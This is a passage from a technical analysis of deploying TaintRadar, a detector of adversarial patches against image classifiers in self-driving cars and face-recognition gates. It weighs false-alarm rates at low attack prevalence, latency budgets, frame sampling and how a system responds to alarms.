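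The owner could make the frames less alike by spreading them over two seconds, during which a visitor turns his head or a car gets closer to a sign. This should make the vote more reliable, but it delays the alarm further. A gate could use this method, but a car usually couldn't wait that long.

### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if hardly anyone attacks the system. If $\pi$ is the share of images that are attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

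$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose an office gate photographs 2,000 people a day, and one visitor in 100,000, or one every 50 days, wears adversarial glasses that fool the face recognizer. At TaintRadar's rates for digital glasses (a TPR of 73.42% and an FPR of 5.50%), the gate raises about 110 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 7,500 is real.

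Even if the FPR were halved, only about one alarm in 3,750 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.0007%, and nothing in Li's results suggests that TaintRadar can reach that rate without missing most attacks. A guard who gets thousands of false alarms may well stop checking them before the first real one.

The detector can still be useful, because its false alarms only take up the guard's time. An attacker who would otherwise get in has to pass a second check about three times out of four. Whether this is worth 110 interruptions a day depends on what the door protects.

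### Fitting the check into the budget

A system can save time by continuing its other work while the detector runs. TaintRadar can't start until the network has made its prediction, but a self-driving car can plan its path while TaintRadar checks that prediction. AutoCast's path planning took 24 ms on average, so overlapping the two would reduce the total delay from 159 ms to about 135 ms. The car still waits for the check before acting, so the overlap doesn't expose it to additional attacks. The detector needs its own processor, though, because sharing one with the driving software would slow both down.

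Another way is to check only some frames. At 30 frames a second, TaintRadar could check every third frame on a single card like Li's, with 21 ms to spare. A printed patch usually stays in view for many frames, so the detector would have several chances to detect it. Neighbouring frames are similar, which weakens voting but also means that skipping some loses little. But an alarm could come up to 146 ms after the patch first appears, and an attack that lasts only one or two frames might go unchecked. An attacker using a screen instead of a printed sticker could time the patch to appear between checks, so the system should choose at random which frames to check.

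The system can also act immediately and check afterwards. The 100 ms limit from the driving tests then doesn't apply, because the check no longer delays the steering. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.1 metres in 79 ms, so if it misreads a stop sign from 40 metres away, it has plenty of time to correct the mistake. This is probably the strongest support for Li's claim that TaintRadar suits time-bounded systems. The car must be able to reverse whatever it did before the check finished, such as accelerating slightly, so this approach doesn't work if a collision could happen first.

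A gate can use the same approach, because an alarm after 79 ms would probably come before the visitor has opened the door. SentiNet takes 7.73 seconds, so it would be too slow to stop anyone, but it could still mark the recording for a guard.

Even if the checking happens afterwards, a single card is too slow to check every frame at 30 frames a second. After ten seconds, it would have 173 unchecked frames and would need almost 14 more seconds to check them. The delay would keep growing, so the system has to skip frames or use three cards.

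### What to do on an alarm

A car that braked hard at every alarm would do so about 180 times an hour, even at the low FPR from the banana videos. A milder response would be to treat only the suspicious label as unreliable. The car could keep to the last reliable speed limit reading, check its map and classify the sign again from closer up. If the alarms continue, it could slow down gradually or prompt the driver to take over.

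TaintRadar could also suggest a replacement label without extra computation, because it has already run the network on the image with the suspicious region covered. If the region was a patch, the new top label may well be right. But a false alarm on a clean, correctly classified image means that covering the region pushed the correct label down the ranking, so the replacement is always wrong. At an FPR of 6.25%, always using the replacement would reduce clean accuracy by about six points.

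Defences that cover or repair the patch have an advantage here because they raise no alarm and let the system continue. Their mistakes can reduce precision on clean images, which fell by about three points with NutNet and did not fall with SAC. For a car, a small loss of precision is more tolerable than an emergency stop every few seconds.

When a detector at a gate raises an alarm, the simplest response is to ask the visitor to take off any glasses and look at the camera again. This delays an honest visitor by a few seconds and makes an attacker give up the disguise. The guard needs to come over only if the second photograph also raises an alarm.
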